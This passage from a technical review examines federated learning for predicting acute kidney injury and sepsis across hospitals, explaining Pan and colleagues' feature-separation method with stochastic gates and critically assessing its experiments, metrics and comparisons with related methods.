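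The researchers had first built a model at Taichung to predict AKI 24 hours ahead from 21 features, including urine output, creatinine and the use of diuretics. Its AUROC was 0.911 on later patients there and between 0.760 and 0.865 at the other four hospitals. The lowest AUROC was at the smallest hospital, where 67% of patients developed AKI.

A federated model trained on patients from 2018 and 2019 at all five hospitals was compared with the Taichung model on patients from 2020. The federated model's AUROC was higher by 0.012 to 0.039 at the four hospitals other than Taichung, and by 0.003 at Taichung, where the difference was not statistically significant.

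These are real gains over importing a model, but they don't show that the hospitals needed one another's data. Unlike the Taichung model, the federated model had trained on each test hospital's own patients, so a local model at each hospital might have done as well or better. In the earlier study of six American health systems, refitting a model on local patients alone raised its AUROC considerably. Huang and colleagues trained neither local models at the other four hospitals nor a pooled model, so their study mainly shows that a federation of this kind can work in practice.

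### Experiments on sepsis

In *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, Düsing and Cimiano (2025) simulated a federation of seven intensive care units at the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. They used data from 28,610 patients and an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads measurements in time order. The overall AUROC was 0.761 for local models, 0.806 for the federated model and 0.820 for the pooled model.

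These are micro AUROCs. The macro AUROCs are 0.745, 0.775 and 0.788, so the average gain within a unit was about 0.03, compared with 0.044 for the micro AUROC. The federated model outperformed every unit's own model, by 0.009 to 0.069.

In the neurosurgical unit, the AUROC was 0.614 with a local model, 0.634 with the federated model and 0.718 with the pooled model. The other units' data therefore helped predict risk for these patients, but federated training captured little of this benefit. Conditional shift can't easily explain the gap between the federated and pooled models, because both use a single model for all the units. Client drift is a plausible cause, since the units made three passes through their data between rounds of averaging.

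Düsing and Cimiano focused mainly on early warning. Their model repeatedly used six hours of data to predict whether the patient would have developed sepsis by hour 30 of the stay. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of septic patients a model identifies with the share of its alarms that are correct. The federated model's score was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the local models' when predicting 25 hours ahead, and 0.01 to 0.06 higher when predicting one hour ahead. It also identified septic patients about two hours earlier on average.

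The time to hour 30 is not the time to sepsis, and the paper describes no step that removes data from after the onset. If a patient became septic at hour 5, a prediction at hour 23 would count as seven hours early, even though it came 18 hours after onset. The model also received the SOFA score, which is part of the definition of sepsis. All three kinds of model had these advantages, so the comparison between them is still informative, but the two hours may not give doctors extra warning.

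*Leakage-Aware Federated Learning for ICU Sepsis Early Warning* (2026) deals with this problem more carefully. It describes experiments on 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, and leaves out the feature that counts hours in intensive care because that feature can give away the timing of sepsis. The researchers trained local models on one system and tested them on the other. Federated LSTMs generally did better than the local ones, while transformers (a newer type of network) gained less from federated training. As in Taiwan, part of the gain may come from training on the test system's own patients, since a federation of two systems has to include both.

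The same researchers tested several sources of inflated results on MIMIC-IV. AUROC rose when they split a patient's stay between training and test data. It also rose by 0.037 when they added inputs showing which measurements were missing. Some of this 0.037 gain may reflect the hospital's testing practices, which might differ elsewhere.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, used the records of only 648 abdominal surgery patients from three separate Chinese hospitals. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.903 and the federated model 0.890. The federation was probably simulated, as the researchers needed all the records in one place to train the pooled model.

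| Hospital | Training patients | Of these, septic | Test patients | Of these, septic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 371 | 123 | 167 | 50 |
| B | 58 | 8 | 28 | 7 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment is close to a single-hospital study, because hospital A supplied 82% of the training patients and 86% of the test patients. Every patient from hospital C was septic, so training there could only raise the predictions of its copy of the model, and nobody tested the result there. The test set had 57 septic patients, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.06, much larger than the difference between the models. At the thresholds used, the pooled model identified 36 of the 57 and the federated model identified 32.

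Tian and colleagues also measured how stronger privacy protection affected the model's performance. The parameters that hospitals send to the server might reveal something about patients, so the researchers added random noise to each hospital's updates. The AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.792 with the least noise they tried and to 0.638 with the most. Performance would probably fall most at small hospitals, because this method adds more noise when there are fewer patients.

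## How feature separation works

A shared model cannot suit every hospital under conditional shift, and a hospital with only 13 septic patients has very little data for training a local model. Pan and colleagues try to avoid both problems by splitting the features into two groups. All the hospitals jointly train one network on the features whose link to the outcome is the same everywhere, and each hospital trains its own network on the features whose link varies.

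### Three groups of features

Write X for the full set of K = 358 features, Y for the outcome and Pₘ for probabilities at hospital m, with M hospitals in total. The method divides X into three groups:

- **Stable features (S)** predict the outcome in the same way at every hospital: P₁(Y | S) = … = P_M(Y | S).
- **Domain-specific features (D)** also help to predict the outcome, but their relationship to it differs between hospitals.
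- **Conditional-irrelevant features (C)** add nothing once the others are known: Pₘ(Y | S, D, C) = Pₘ(Y | S, D).

A feature in C may still be related to the outcome. For example, the highest creatinine of the day predicts AKI well on its own, but it may add no information beyond the first and last values.

Stability is a property of the whole set S, so a feature's group can depend on what else the hospitals record. Furosemide in the earlier example would be unstable on its own, but stable if S also included the reason for the prescription.

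If S is stable, a hospital's overall rate of the condition must equal the average of P(Y | S) over its patients. Sepsis rates in Pan's cohort run from 0.4% to 20.2%, so the hospitals' patients would have to differ enough in their stable features to explain that whole range. If much of the range comes from how staff document infections, ordinary clinical measurements can hardly meet the definition of stability.

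### Stochastic gates

There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to sort 358 features into three groups, so nobody can try them all. Pan and colleagues instead learn the sorting during training, with a device called a stochastic gate. Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, attach a gate to each feature, which multiplies the feature by a number z between 0 (closed) and 1 (open):

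z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

Here ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn again at each training step. Training adjusts μ, while σ stays at 0.5. Each μ starts at 0.5, so at first a gate has a 16% chance of being closed, a 16% chance of being fully open and a 68% chance of being in between.

Training works by following slopes, but the number of features in use has no useful slope because it changes in jumps. The noise gives each gate a probability of being at least partly open, and this probability changes smoothly. It equals Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and falls from 84% at μ = 0.5 to 16% at μ = −0.5. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open gates, which training can then reduce.

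The noise also allows a closed gate to reopen. Without it, a gate that closes early stays closed, because a feature multiplied by zero has no effect on the loss. In one of Yamada's simulations, the gate of a useful feature reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data. After training, each gate takes the fixed value max(0, min(1, μ)), without noise.

Yamada and colleagues tested the gates on breast cancer data with 221 features, of which 200 were randomly chosen genes that they presumed irrelevant. Their model kept two features and ranked patients' survival slightly better than a random forest that used all 221 (0.633 against 0.626 on a scale like AUROC's). But they found that gates may not settle at 0 or 1 when the signal is weak, and that training until the gates do settle can cause overfitting. They suggest stopping early and applying a cut-off such as 0.5 to the gates.

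Near-duplicate features are another difficulty because it's unclear which one a gate should keep. Pan's data contain many, since most laboratory tests and vital signs supply four features each. Two training runs could plausibly keep different features from the same test.

### Two gates and two kinds of network

Pan and colleagues give each feature two gates in sequence. A relevance gate, z₁, decides whether the model uses the feature at all. A stability gate, z₂, then decides which network receives it. The article describes this in words, and the simplest formula that fits the description is

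s = x · z₁ · z₂ and d = x · z₁ · (1 − z₂)

where x is the feature's value, s is what goes to the shared network and d is what goes to the hospital's own network. While z₂ is between 0 and 1, both networks receive part of the feature.

All hospitals use the same gates, so lispro cannot be stable at one and domain-specific at another. *GRAFT* (2026), which uses stochastic gates to predict survival times, likewise applies one set of gates to all patients to learn which features matter in the population. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) instead lets the gates vary with context. If the hospital were the context, the model could drop a drug at one hospital and keep it at another. Pan's model can get much the same effect when a hospital's own network learns to ignore the drug.

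The shared network is G and hospital m's own network is Hₘ (the article also calls it Lₘ in one place). Both are multilayer perceptrons, the plainest type of neural network. The predicted risk is

ŷ = σ(G(s) + Hₘ(d))

where σ is now the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns log-odds a into a probability. G's output is therefore a starting log-odds that is the same everywhere, and Hₘ's output is the local adjustment.

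Bayes' rule shows when this sum is exactly right. For a patient with stable features s and domain-specific features d,

log-odds of Y given s and d = log-odds of Y given s + ln[Pₘ(d | Y = 1, s) / Pₘ(d | Y = 0, s)]

G can learn the first term on the right because it is the same at every hospital. Hₘ never receives s, so it can learn the second term only if that term does not depend on s. This condition holds if s and d are unrelated among patients with the same outcome. It would fail if d included a drug that doctors give mainly to patients with high creatinine, and the model's predictions would then be approximations.

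### One patient at two hospitals

Take a toy version with two hospitals of equal size and three yes-or-no features: high creatinine, lispro and a multivitamin. At both hospitals, 30% of patients have high creatinine, and the risk of AKI is 20% for them and 4% for everyone else. Lispro use differs:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with AKI who had received lispro | 30% | 15% |
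| Other patients who had received lispro | 15% | 30% |
| Hₘ for a patient on lispro | ln(30/15) = +0.69 | ln(15/30) = −0.69 |
| Hₘ for a patient not on lispro | ln(70/85) = −0.19 | ln(85/70) = +0.19 |

Suppose that these percentages are the same at both creatinine levels, so the sum is exact, and that the multivitamin is unrelated to AKI.

Suppose a patient with high creatinine receives both lispro and the multivitamin. The relevance gate is closed for the multivitamin and open for creatinine and lispro. The stability gate sends creatinine to G and lispro to Hₘ. G gives ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 at either hospital. Hₘ adds 0.69 at A, for a total of −1.39 + 0.69 = −0.69 and a risk of 33%. It subtracts 0.69 at B, for a total of −1.39 − 0.69 = −2.08 and a risk of 11%. An otherwise identical patient who is not on lispro has a risk of 17% at A and 23% at B.

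A pooled model without hospital-specific parameters would learn no overall link between lispro and AKI, because the two hospitals' patterns cancel. It would predict a 20% risk of AKI for all four of these patients.

### What training minimises

The total loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + 0.2 × L_stable + 0.1 × L_reg

Pan and colleagues chose the weights 0.2 and 0.1 by grid search, which tries combinations of settings and compares them on validation patients. They used the same search to set the learning rate to 0.01 and the weight decay, a mild penalty on large parameters, to 0.0001. They used these settings for both tasks.

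**L_pred**, the prediction loss, is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly the predicted risks fit the outcomes. It is averaged within each hospital and then summed over hospitals. Every hospital counts equally, so in the sepsis task one patient at the smallest hospital has 2.6 times the influence of one at the largest.

**L_reg** is the share of the 358 features that the relevance gates let through. It pushes the gates to close on features that contribute too little. The effect is weak, since dropping one feature lowers the loss by only 0.1/358, or about 0.0003. For comparison, a model that used only each hospital's AKI rate would have an L_pred of about 1.7.

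**L_stable** checks whether the features in S are stable, and is the sum of two terms. One is the disagreement term, L_disc, which uses an auxiliary network Gₘ at each hospital to estimate Pₘ(Y | S) by predicting the outcome from S. L_disc is the average distance between σ(G(s)) and σ(Gₘ(s)), summed over hospitals. Each auxiliary network must learn from its own hospital's outcomes, because a network trained only to reduce the disagreement could copy G.

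The gradient term, L_grad, uses G without Hₘ. It sums the squared slopes of each hospital's prediction loss with respect to every parameter of G. It is zero only if no small change to G would improve the fit at any hospital. L_grad therefore penalises the opposing slopes that Sattler and colleagues use to group participants.

In the toy example, G is a plain logistic model. If the stability gate wrongly sends lispro to G, these terms are strong enough to make G's best weight for lispro zero.

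- L_pred is 0.010 higher than with the correct sorting.
- The auxiliary networks predict 33% at A and 11% at B for the patient above, while G predicts 20%. If the distance is the absolute difference in risk, L_disc adds 0.009 to the total loss after weighting. If it is the squared difference, the term adds only 0.0005.
- The slopes for lispro's weight are −0.011 at A and +0.011 at B, so L_grad adds just 0.00005 after weighting, though it could be larger in a network with many parameters.

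The article's formula labels the distance only as "DIST", so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose a distance measure, and the choice is important. In this example, the reason to move lispro is mostly or entirely the gain in prediction.

A more serious gap is that the loss doesn't reward classifying creatinine as stable. Suppose the stability gate sends creatinine to the hospitals' own networks along with lispro. With enough data, each Hₘ can learn both effects, so L_pred is unchanged. G then predicts the average AKI rate of 8.8% for everyone, which is correct on average at both hospitals, so L_stable is zero. L_reg doesn't change either, because the model still uses two features. The total loss is therefore the same as with the correct sorting.

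With limited data, sharing should help because G learns creatinine's effect from every hospital's cases. But the benefit is in predictions for new patients, and separate networks can fit the training patients at least as well. Choosing the loss weights on validation patients may favour settings that share more, though only indirectly. Penalising domain-specific features more heavily than stable ones would remove the ambiguity.

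Differences in prevalence also interfere with L_stable. If a hospital labels few patients as septic, G's predictions won't match its labels well, whichever features are in S. Hₘ can correct the final prediction with a constant, but both parts of L_stable test G without Hₘ. Giving each hospital its own constant in those tests would let a feature count as stable when only the overall rate differs between hospitals.

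### What the hospitals send

Pan and colleagues leave the federated procedure to a supplement, and their main article says only that no data leave the sites during training. The loss terms still show which parts the hospitals need to share. A minimal version of one round would be:

1. The server sends every hospital the values of μ for both sets of gates and the parameters of G.
2. Each hospital draws the gate noise, sorts its patients' features and updates its own Hₘ and Gₘ, which stay in the building.
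3. Each hospital calculates the slopes of its part of the loss with respect to the gates and G, and sends these slopes back.
4. The server adds them up, includes the slope of L_reg, which needs no patient data, and updates the gates and G.

For 358 features, the two sets of gates have 716 values of μ. If G had a single hidden layer of ten units, as in Rajendran and colleagues' network, it would have 3,601 parameters, so with the μ values, each message would contain about 4,300 numbers. L_grad adds computation because training has to calculate second derivatives, but each hospital can do that on its own.

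L_pred and L_stable are sums over hospitals, so this procedure minimises the same loss as training on pooled records with the same networks. If the hospitals updated G and the gates several times before reporting back, client drift could return.

### Where the idea comes from

The stability condition comes from invariant prediction, which looks for relationships that hold in every environment with available data. An environment can be a hospital, a country or a period. In 2016, Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction, which assumes that direct causes produce an outcome in the same way even when other parts of the system change. The method searches for a set of variables that predicts the outcome with the same pattern of errors in every environment. The number of possible sets doubles with each added variable, so an exhaustive search over 358 features is infeasible.

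Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search with a penalty that a neural network can train on. They illustrate the aim with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and a consequence X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the first noise term both have variance v, which differs between environments, and the second noise term always has variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Predicting Y from both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of v/(v + 1), which is 0.91 when v = 10 and 0.95 when v = 20. A model trained in those two environments would rely mostly on X₂ and would do badly where v = 0.1, because the correct coefficient there is 0.09. In a hospital, X₂ might be a treatment that staff start once they notice the condition developing.

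Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) multiplies the model's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to w. L_grad is similar but uses the slopes for all of G's parameters, so it tests the features G receives as well as its predictions. In the toy example with lispro in G, the lispro weight is zero and G correctly predicts 20% on average for patients with high creatinine at both hospitals. IRM's penalty is therefore zero, but L_grad is positive because each hospital's loss would be lower with a different lispro weight.

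Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model with no features can be invariant. Such a model predicts poorly, so their prediction loss penalizes it. Pan's prediction loss doesn't penalize an empty S, because Hₘ can make up for whatever G lacks.

Another approach makes the features' distributions match across environments. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) does this for change over time by reweighting earlier patients to resemble later ones. Stability in Pan's sense does not require matching distributions, because covariate shift leaves the risk for given features unchanged.

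Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria developed "shift-stable" clinical prediction models, which start from a causal diagram. Experts mark the relationships they expect to change between hospitals, and the model avoids relying on those relationships. This method uses medical knowledge that Pan's gates do not, but it needs a credible diagram, which would be laborious to draw for 237 medications.

Pan and colleagues keep unstable features for local use, whereas invariant prediction normally discards them. The idea comes from multi-task learning, where related tasks share some parameters and keep others separate. *Using Class and Domain Information to Address Domain Shift in Federated Learning* applies a similar division to images by learning separate features for what a picture shows and for its source. Those features exist only inside the network, whereas Pan's gates produce a list of named drugs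 and tests that a doctor can check.

### Are seven hospitals enough?

Theory suggests that invariance penalties need many environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some hidden features have a fixed relationship to the outcome and others, the environmental features, do not. With linear models and unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features. Seven hospitals would therefore be enough for at most six environmental features.

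The failure happens because unstable features can combine into a feature that looks stable. Suppose test P is on average 1 unit higher in patients who develop the condition at hospital A and 3 units higher at B, while test Q is 3 units higher at A and 1 unit higher at B. If the tests vary equally and independently, their sum is 4 units higher at both hospitals, so it looks stable. At a third hospital, where each test is 1 unit higher, the sum is only 2 units higher.

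Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models is also demanding. It requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of dimensions that the model keeps. For 358 inputs, seven hospitals would satisfy this only if the model discarded no more than five dimensions, while all 208 eICU hospitals would allow it to discard up to 205. They call the theorem pessimistic, and two or three environments were often enough in their experiments, but those experiments used artificial problems with strong, deliberate differences between environments.

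They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a nonlinear model can nearly satisfy the penalty in training and still behave like an ordinary model in a sufficiently different environment. If the links between the environmental features and the outcome are reversed there, the model gets almost every case wrong.

These theorems don't apply directly to Pan's method, because they concern models that build new features from scrambled inputs, while Pan's gates select recorded features. G could add P and Q together, but L_grad would still be positive, because hospital A would benefit from more weight on Q and hospital B from more on P. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that when the variables are observed, causal methods can sometimes guarantee finding all or at least some of the invariant features. Pan and colleagues do not prove such a guarantee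 for their gates.

Even recorded features can look consistent across hospitals by chance. If a drug's effect on predicted risk were equally likely to be positive or negative at each of the seven hospitals, it would have the same sign at all of them in 1 case out of 64. At that rate, about four of 237 medications would look consistent in direction.

Having few septic patients at a hospital can also make a stable feature look unstable. Hospital 7 has 13, and about nine of them are in the training set, which contains 70% of patients. An auxiliary network fitted to nine cases will differ from G largely by chance. Because L_disc gives every hospital equal weight, that difference counts as much as one at hospital 6, which has 459 septic patients.

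### A hospital outside the federation

A new hospital could use the gates and G immediately, but it would have no Hₘ. In the toy example, G alone gives the patient with high creatinine a 20% risk. That is too low if lispro signals risk at the new hospital as it does at A (33%), and too high if the pattern is like B's (11%). The prediction is cautious because it uses only relationships that held at all the training hospitals.

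G may also be less accurate alone than the toy example suggests. L_stable trains G to predict alone, but L_pred, which has five times the weight, trains it to predict together with Hₘ. Whenever the two sets of features are related, the two losses favor different versions of G, and training produces a compromise between them.

If the new hospital has enough labelled patients, it could keep the gates and G fixed and train its own Hₘ, which in the toy example means estimating only lispro's effect. It could also use the Hₘ of a similar hospital, although similar patients don't guarantee similar prescribing. Neither option helps with a drug that the relevance gates dropped because the training hospitals rarely used it. A feature that was stable at the other seven hospitals may also not be stable at the new one.

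Pan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well G would perform on its own. They split each task's patients at random into training, validation and test sets, so the test patients came from the same seven hospitals as the training patients, and each hospital had a trained Hₘ.

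## What the feature-separation experiment found

Pan and colleagues compared seven methods, and theirs had the highest average AUROC for both AKI and sepsis. It beat the next best by 0.008 for AKI and 0.024 for sepsis. The features it chose mostly make medical sense, but the evidence that the "stable" ones are stable is weak, especially for sepsis.

### The methods compared

The experiment used seven eICU hospitals and 358 features, with 24,246 patients in the AKI task and 24,073 in the sepsis task. Pan and colleagues put 70% of patients in the training set, 15% in the validation set and 15% in the test set, at random but with the same share of positive patients in each. They ran every method ten times and averaged the results. These were the six alternatives:

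- Pooled is one model trained on all seven hospitals' records together.
- Indiv is a separate local model for each hospital.
- Indiv-L2 also gives each hospital its own model, but a penalty on the differences between the models' parameters keeps them similar.
- RMTL (regularised multi-task learning) splits each hospital's parameters into a part that all hospitals share and a local correction, and penalises large corrections.
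- MAN (multi-task adversarial network) has shared layers and local layers. A second network tries to guess the hospital from the shared layers' output, and training adjusts those layers to make guessing hard.
- APPLE builds each hospital's model as a blend of all the hospitals' models.

APPLE was the strongest competitor overall, and the only one of the six designed for federated learning. Luo and Wu (2021), in *Adapt to Adaptation*, define hospital i's model as

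wᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ cⱼ

where cⱼ is a "core model" that hospital j sends to the server and pᵢⱼ is the weight that hospital i gives it. In each round, hospital i downloads the other core models, holds them fixed, and adjusts its own core model and its weights to fit its own patients. A penalty holds the weights near the hospitals' shares of the patients, as in FedAvg, and fades as training goes on. Luo and Wu warn that without it, each hospital could quickly end up giving almost all the weight to its own model.

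Each APPLE weight applies to a whole core model. If hospital B's model has a useful creatinine weight and a misleading lispro weight, hospital A can't take more of one without taking more of the other, although A's own core model can partly compensate. Pan's gates control this separately for each feature. Luo and Wu tested APPLE on four image collections divided among 12 simulated participants, which is a rather different problem from hospital records with a few dozen positive patients.

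### The scores

These are the average AUROCs, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in brackets.

| Method | Macro, AKI | Macro, sepsis | Micro, AKI | Micro, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature separation | 0.754 (0.019) | 0.783 (0.025) | 0.753 (0.017) | 0.826 (0.016) |
| APPLE | 0.746 (0.018) | 0.759 (0.023) | 0.748 (0.018) | 0.824 (0.012) |
| RMTL | 0.744 (0.023) | 0.744 (0.024) | 0.742 (0.021) | 0.811 (0.023) |
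| Pooled | 0.740 (0.023) | 0.752 (0.030) | 0.738 (0.019) | 0.805 (0.024) |
| Indiv-L2 | 0.709 (0.017) | 0.759 (0.034) | 0.706 (0.018) | 0.808 (0.018) |
| Indiv | 0.690 (0.021) | 0.737 (0.043) | 0.680 (0.022) | 0.775 (0.021) |
| MAN | 0.674 (0.024) | 0.736 (0.037) | 0.673 (0.019) | 0.784 (0.028) |

Feature separation had the highest AUROC at three of the seven hospitals for AKI and at four for sepsis. It beat both the pooled and the local models at every hospital in both tasks, and it ranked first or second in 13 of the 14 comparisons. In the other, sepsis at hospital 2, it ranked fourth with 0.701, behind MAN's 0.709. It beat APPLE at five of the seven hospitals in each task.

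The gain over pooling varied between hospitals. For AKI, it was smallest at hospital 5 (0.679 against 0.674 with pooling), even though that hospital's AKI patients stand apart from all the others in a plot of all the features. The gain at hospital 1 was 0.035. This can happen because unusual patients don't need a separate model if the risk for given features is the same as elsewhere.

MAN did worse than the local models for AKI and about the same for sepsis. Its training removes information that identifies the hospital from the shared layers, and some of that information can be useful when hospitals have different patients. Adversarial training is also hard to tune, and the main article lists settings only for the new method.

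RMTL is the closest control for sorting features, since it combines a shared part with a local correction for every feature. Feature separation beat it by 0.010 for AKI and 0.039 for sepsis. But sorting is not the only difference between the two methods, because Pan's gates also drop some features altogether. A cleaner test would keep Pan's two kinds of network but either send every feature to both or sort the features at random.

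The ablation in the main article (a test that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute) leaves out types of input instead of parts of the loss. These are the macro AUROCs with each type alone:

| Input | AKI | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.582 | 0.606 |
| Laboratory tests and vital signs | 0.695 | 0.735 |
| Medications | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Everything | 0.754 | 0.783 |

Medications alone predict about as well as laboratory tests and vital signs, and using all the inputs is clearly better than using either group alone. This is a good reason to keep medications in the model, even though they vary so much between hospitals. The experiment doesn't show that the stability loss or the second gate contributes anything.

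### Why the micro figure for sepsis says little

For sepsis, feature separation and APPLE have nearly the same micro AUROC (0.826 and 0.824), but their macro AUROCs differ by 0.024. A model can raise its micro AUROC just by identifying each patient's hospital, and in this cohort the gain is large. The published counts imply that assigning every patient their hospital's sepsis rate would give a micro AUROC of 0.80, which is higher than that of the local models or MAN.

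The same method would score only 0.57 for AKI, because AKI rates differ much less between hospitals. The micro and macro figures for AKI therefore lead to nearly the same conclusion, while for sepsis only the macro figure is very informative about how well a model ranks the patients on a ward.

### Three septic patients and two

The macro figure has its own weakness because each hospital counts for one seventh of it, however few septic patients the hospital has. Hospital 5 had 21 septic patients and hospital 7 had 13, so their test sets contained about three and two septic patients, respectively. If one of hospital 7's two is ranked above only 50% of the non-septic patients instead of 90%, the hospital's AUROC falls by 0.2 and the macro AUROC by 0.029, more than feature separation's whole lead.

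The reported standard deviations don't seem to include this uncertainty. If each of the ten runs had drawn a new test set, the AUROCs at these two hospitals should have had a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 just from the change in septic patients. The reported standard deviations for these hospitals range from 0.023 to 0.067. All ten runs probably used the same split, in which case the standard deviations mostly measure randomness in training.

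If we treat the ten runs as independent, the lead over APPLE is about one standard error for AKI and a little over two for sepsis, so the evidence is weaker for AKI. Pan and colleagues report no significance tests in the main article.

However, the sepsis result doesn't depend on the two hospitals with so few cases. Without them, the macro AUROC is 0.796 for feature separation, 0.770 for Indiv-L2 and 0.767 for both APPLE and the pooled model, a lead about as large as before. Feature separation therefore probably does predict sepsis better than these methods, at least for this split of the patients, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

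Pan and colleagues could have avoided part of the problem by choosing other hospitals. Five of their seven sepsis hospitals match ones that Rajendran and colleagues used, but in place of hospitals 5 and 7, Rajendran's team had two with 172 and 152 septic patients. Tertulino and colleagues required at least 100 deaths at each hospital to avoid this problem, which left about 25 for testing at the smallest. Only four of Pan's seven hospitals had at least 100 septic patients.

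### The missing comparison with FedAvg

The main tables don't include FedAvg, FedProx or SCAFFOLD, so the experiment doesn't show how much feature separation improves on ordinary federated training. In theory, the pooled model is a reasonable stand-in for these methods. In Tertulino's tests on predicting deaths, where the researchers tuned every method by the same rule, the ordinary federated methods came very close to pooling. If the same held here, FedAvg would score around 0.74 for AKI and 0.75 for sepsis.

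The same team's earlier study weakens this assumption. In that study, FedAvg scored well above pooling, and its AUROC for sepsis was at least 0.82 at all seven hospitals. At the five hospitals in both studies, feature separation scored between 0.701 and 0.861.

This doesn't show that plain FedAvg is better, because the later study's task was probably harder. Its local models also scored lower, with 0.696 to 0.776 at the shared hospitals against 0.771 or more in the earlier study. One likely reason is that Pan's team matched the stopping times of patients with and without sepsis, which can lower an AUROC considerably. But all four researchers on the later paper had also worked on the earlier one, and including a FedAvg result would have allowed a direct comparison.

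### The features it chose

For each task, Pan and colleagues list the ten most important features of each kind.

| | Stable | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|
| AKI | first urea nitrogen, first creatinine, age, first and highest systolic blood pressure, first mean blood pressure, first platelet count, lowest temperature, last breathing rate, furosemide | aspirin, heparin, lispro, aspart, nitroglycerin, pantoprazole, docusate, chlorhexidine, glucose (given as a drug), last glucose measurement |
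| Sepsis | piperacillin, vancomycin, body mass index, Black race, highest oxygen saturation, first carbon dioxide pressure, last haematocrit, last sodium, first systolic and lowest diastolic blood pressure | aspirin, heparin, lispro, nitroglycerin, chlorhexidine, glucose (given as a drug), glucagon, ondansetron, fentanyl, last band neutrophils |

In each task, nine of the ten domain-specific features are drugs, compared with one of the stable features for AKI and two for sepsis. The hospital records would lead us to expect this pattern. Six drugs appear on both domain-specific lists. This suggests that the method picks up something about how these hospitals prescribe or record drugs, although the two tasks aren't independent confirmation because they share most of their patients.

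Several of the domain-specific drugs reflect routine care more than illness. Docusate is a stool softener, and chlorhexidine is an antiseptic that staff may use on every ventilated patient or hardly at all, depending on the unit's protocol. The AKI list also includes both lispro and aspart, two nearly interchangeable fast-acting insulins. Pan and colleagues grouped medications by ingredient, which made them separate features. A single feature for fast-acting insulin might have been more stable than either, so better data preparation could reduce the number of features the gates classify as domain-specific.

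Band neutrophils are the only laboratory test on the sepsis list, which fits the earlier finding that laboratories seem to report this test differently.

The method classed furosemide as stable for AKI, which is more surprising because it served earlier as an example of a drug that might signal different risks at different hospitals. Rajendran and colleagues also found it important in all their pooled AKI models and associated with higher risk. It may be stable because doctors at all seven hospitals give it to similar patients, such as those retaining fluid.

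*Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* studied older surgical patients at four centres and found a similar division. Age, the length and type of surgery, the surgical department and a standard grade of fitness for surgery were important at every centre, while lower-ranked features, including medications, varied more. This gives some indirect support to Pan's lists, although serum albumin, a laboratory test, also varied.

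We don't know how reproducible the lists are, because the main article gives one list per task and doesn't report how often each feature appeared in the ten runs.

### What the Shapley curves can show

Pan and colleagues support the division with Shapley values, which measure how much each feature moves a prediction. For one patient, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. A patient's Shapley values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. The researchers drew a curve for each hospital by plotting a feature's Shapley values against the feature's own values.

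The curves for stable features look alike across the seven hospitals, but those for domain-specific features differ. For example, aspirin matters for predicting AKI at hospital 3 and hardly anywhere else. Lispro raises the predicted risk of AKI at hospital 6 and lowers it at the others.

The curves for the stable features are similar across hospitals almost entirely because of the model's design. All seven hospitals use the same shared network for these features, and the model adds that network's output to the local network's output. A creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL therefore contributes in nearly the same way at every hospital, even if its true relationship to the outcome differs between them. Small differences can arise from the mix of other features or from a gate that is only partly open. The domain-specific features go through separately trained networks, whose curves would differ somewhat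 by chance even if the true relationships were identical.

The curves describe the fitted model and don't show whether the features were sorted correctly. To test that, researchers would have to fit a separate model at each hospital and compare the curves for the supposedly stable features. Rajendran's plots of the local models come close to such a test, and in them even the creatinine curve varied between hospitals, though possibly by chance.

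### Can the sepsis features be stable?

Pan and colleagues also used UMAP, which places patients on a flat map so that similar patients lie close together. Patients from different hospitals blend together when the map uses only the stable features, but form more scattered groups when it uses the domain-specific features. The researchers present this as support for the separation.

If the stable features had the same distribution and carried the same risk at every hospital, every hospital would have the same sepsis rate, but the rates range from 0.4% to 20.2%. So either the stable features differ between hospitals in ways that a two-dimensional map doesn't show, or patients with the same stable features have different risks at different hospitals.

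The second seems much more likely, because the hospitals appear to document infection very differently. If the distributions matched, the odds of a sepsis label would be about 65 times higher at hospital 6 than at hospital 7 for otherwise comparable patients. Each hospital's own network can correct for that difference by adding little more than a constant, so the macro AUROC could still be sound. But "stable" would then mean at best that a feature shifts the log-odds by a similar amount at each hospital, which is weaker than the published definition.

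AKI rates range only from 4.8% to 9.6%, so approximate stability is easier to believe there.

The experiment did not include an unseen hospital, which would have most directly tested whether the stable features carry over. It also did not measure calibration. The published loss gives no extra weight to positive patients, which is a good sign for calibration because such weights badly inflated the predicted risks in Tertulino's models. None of the nine earlier federated studies that Tertulino and colleagues reviewed reported calibration either.

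### Antibiotics as a warning of sepsis

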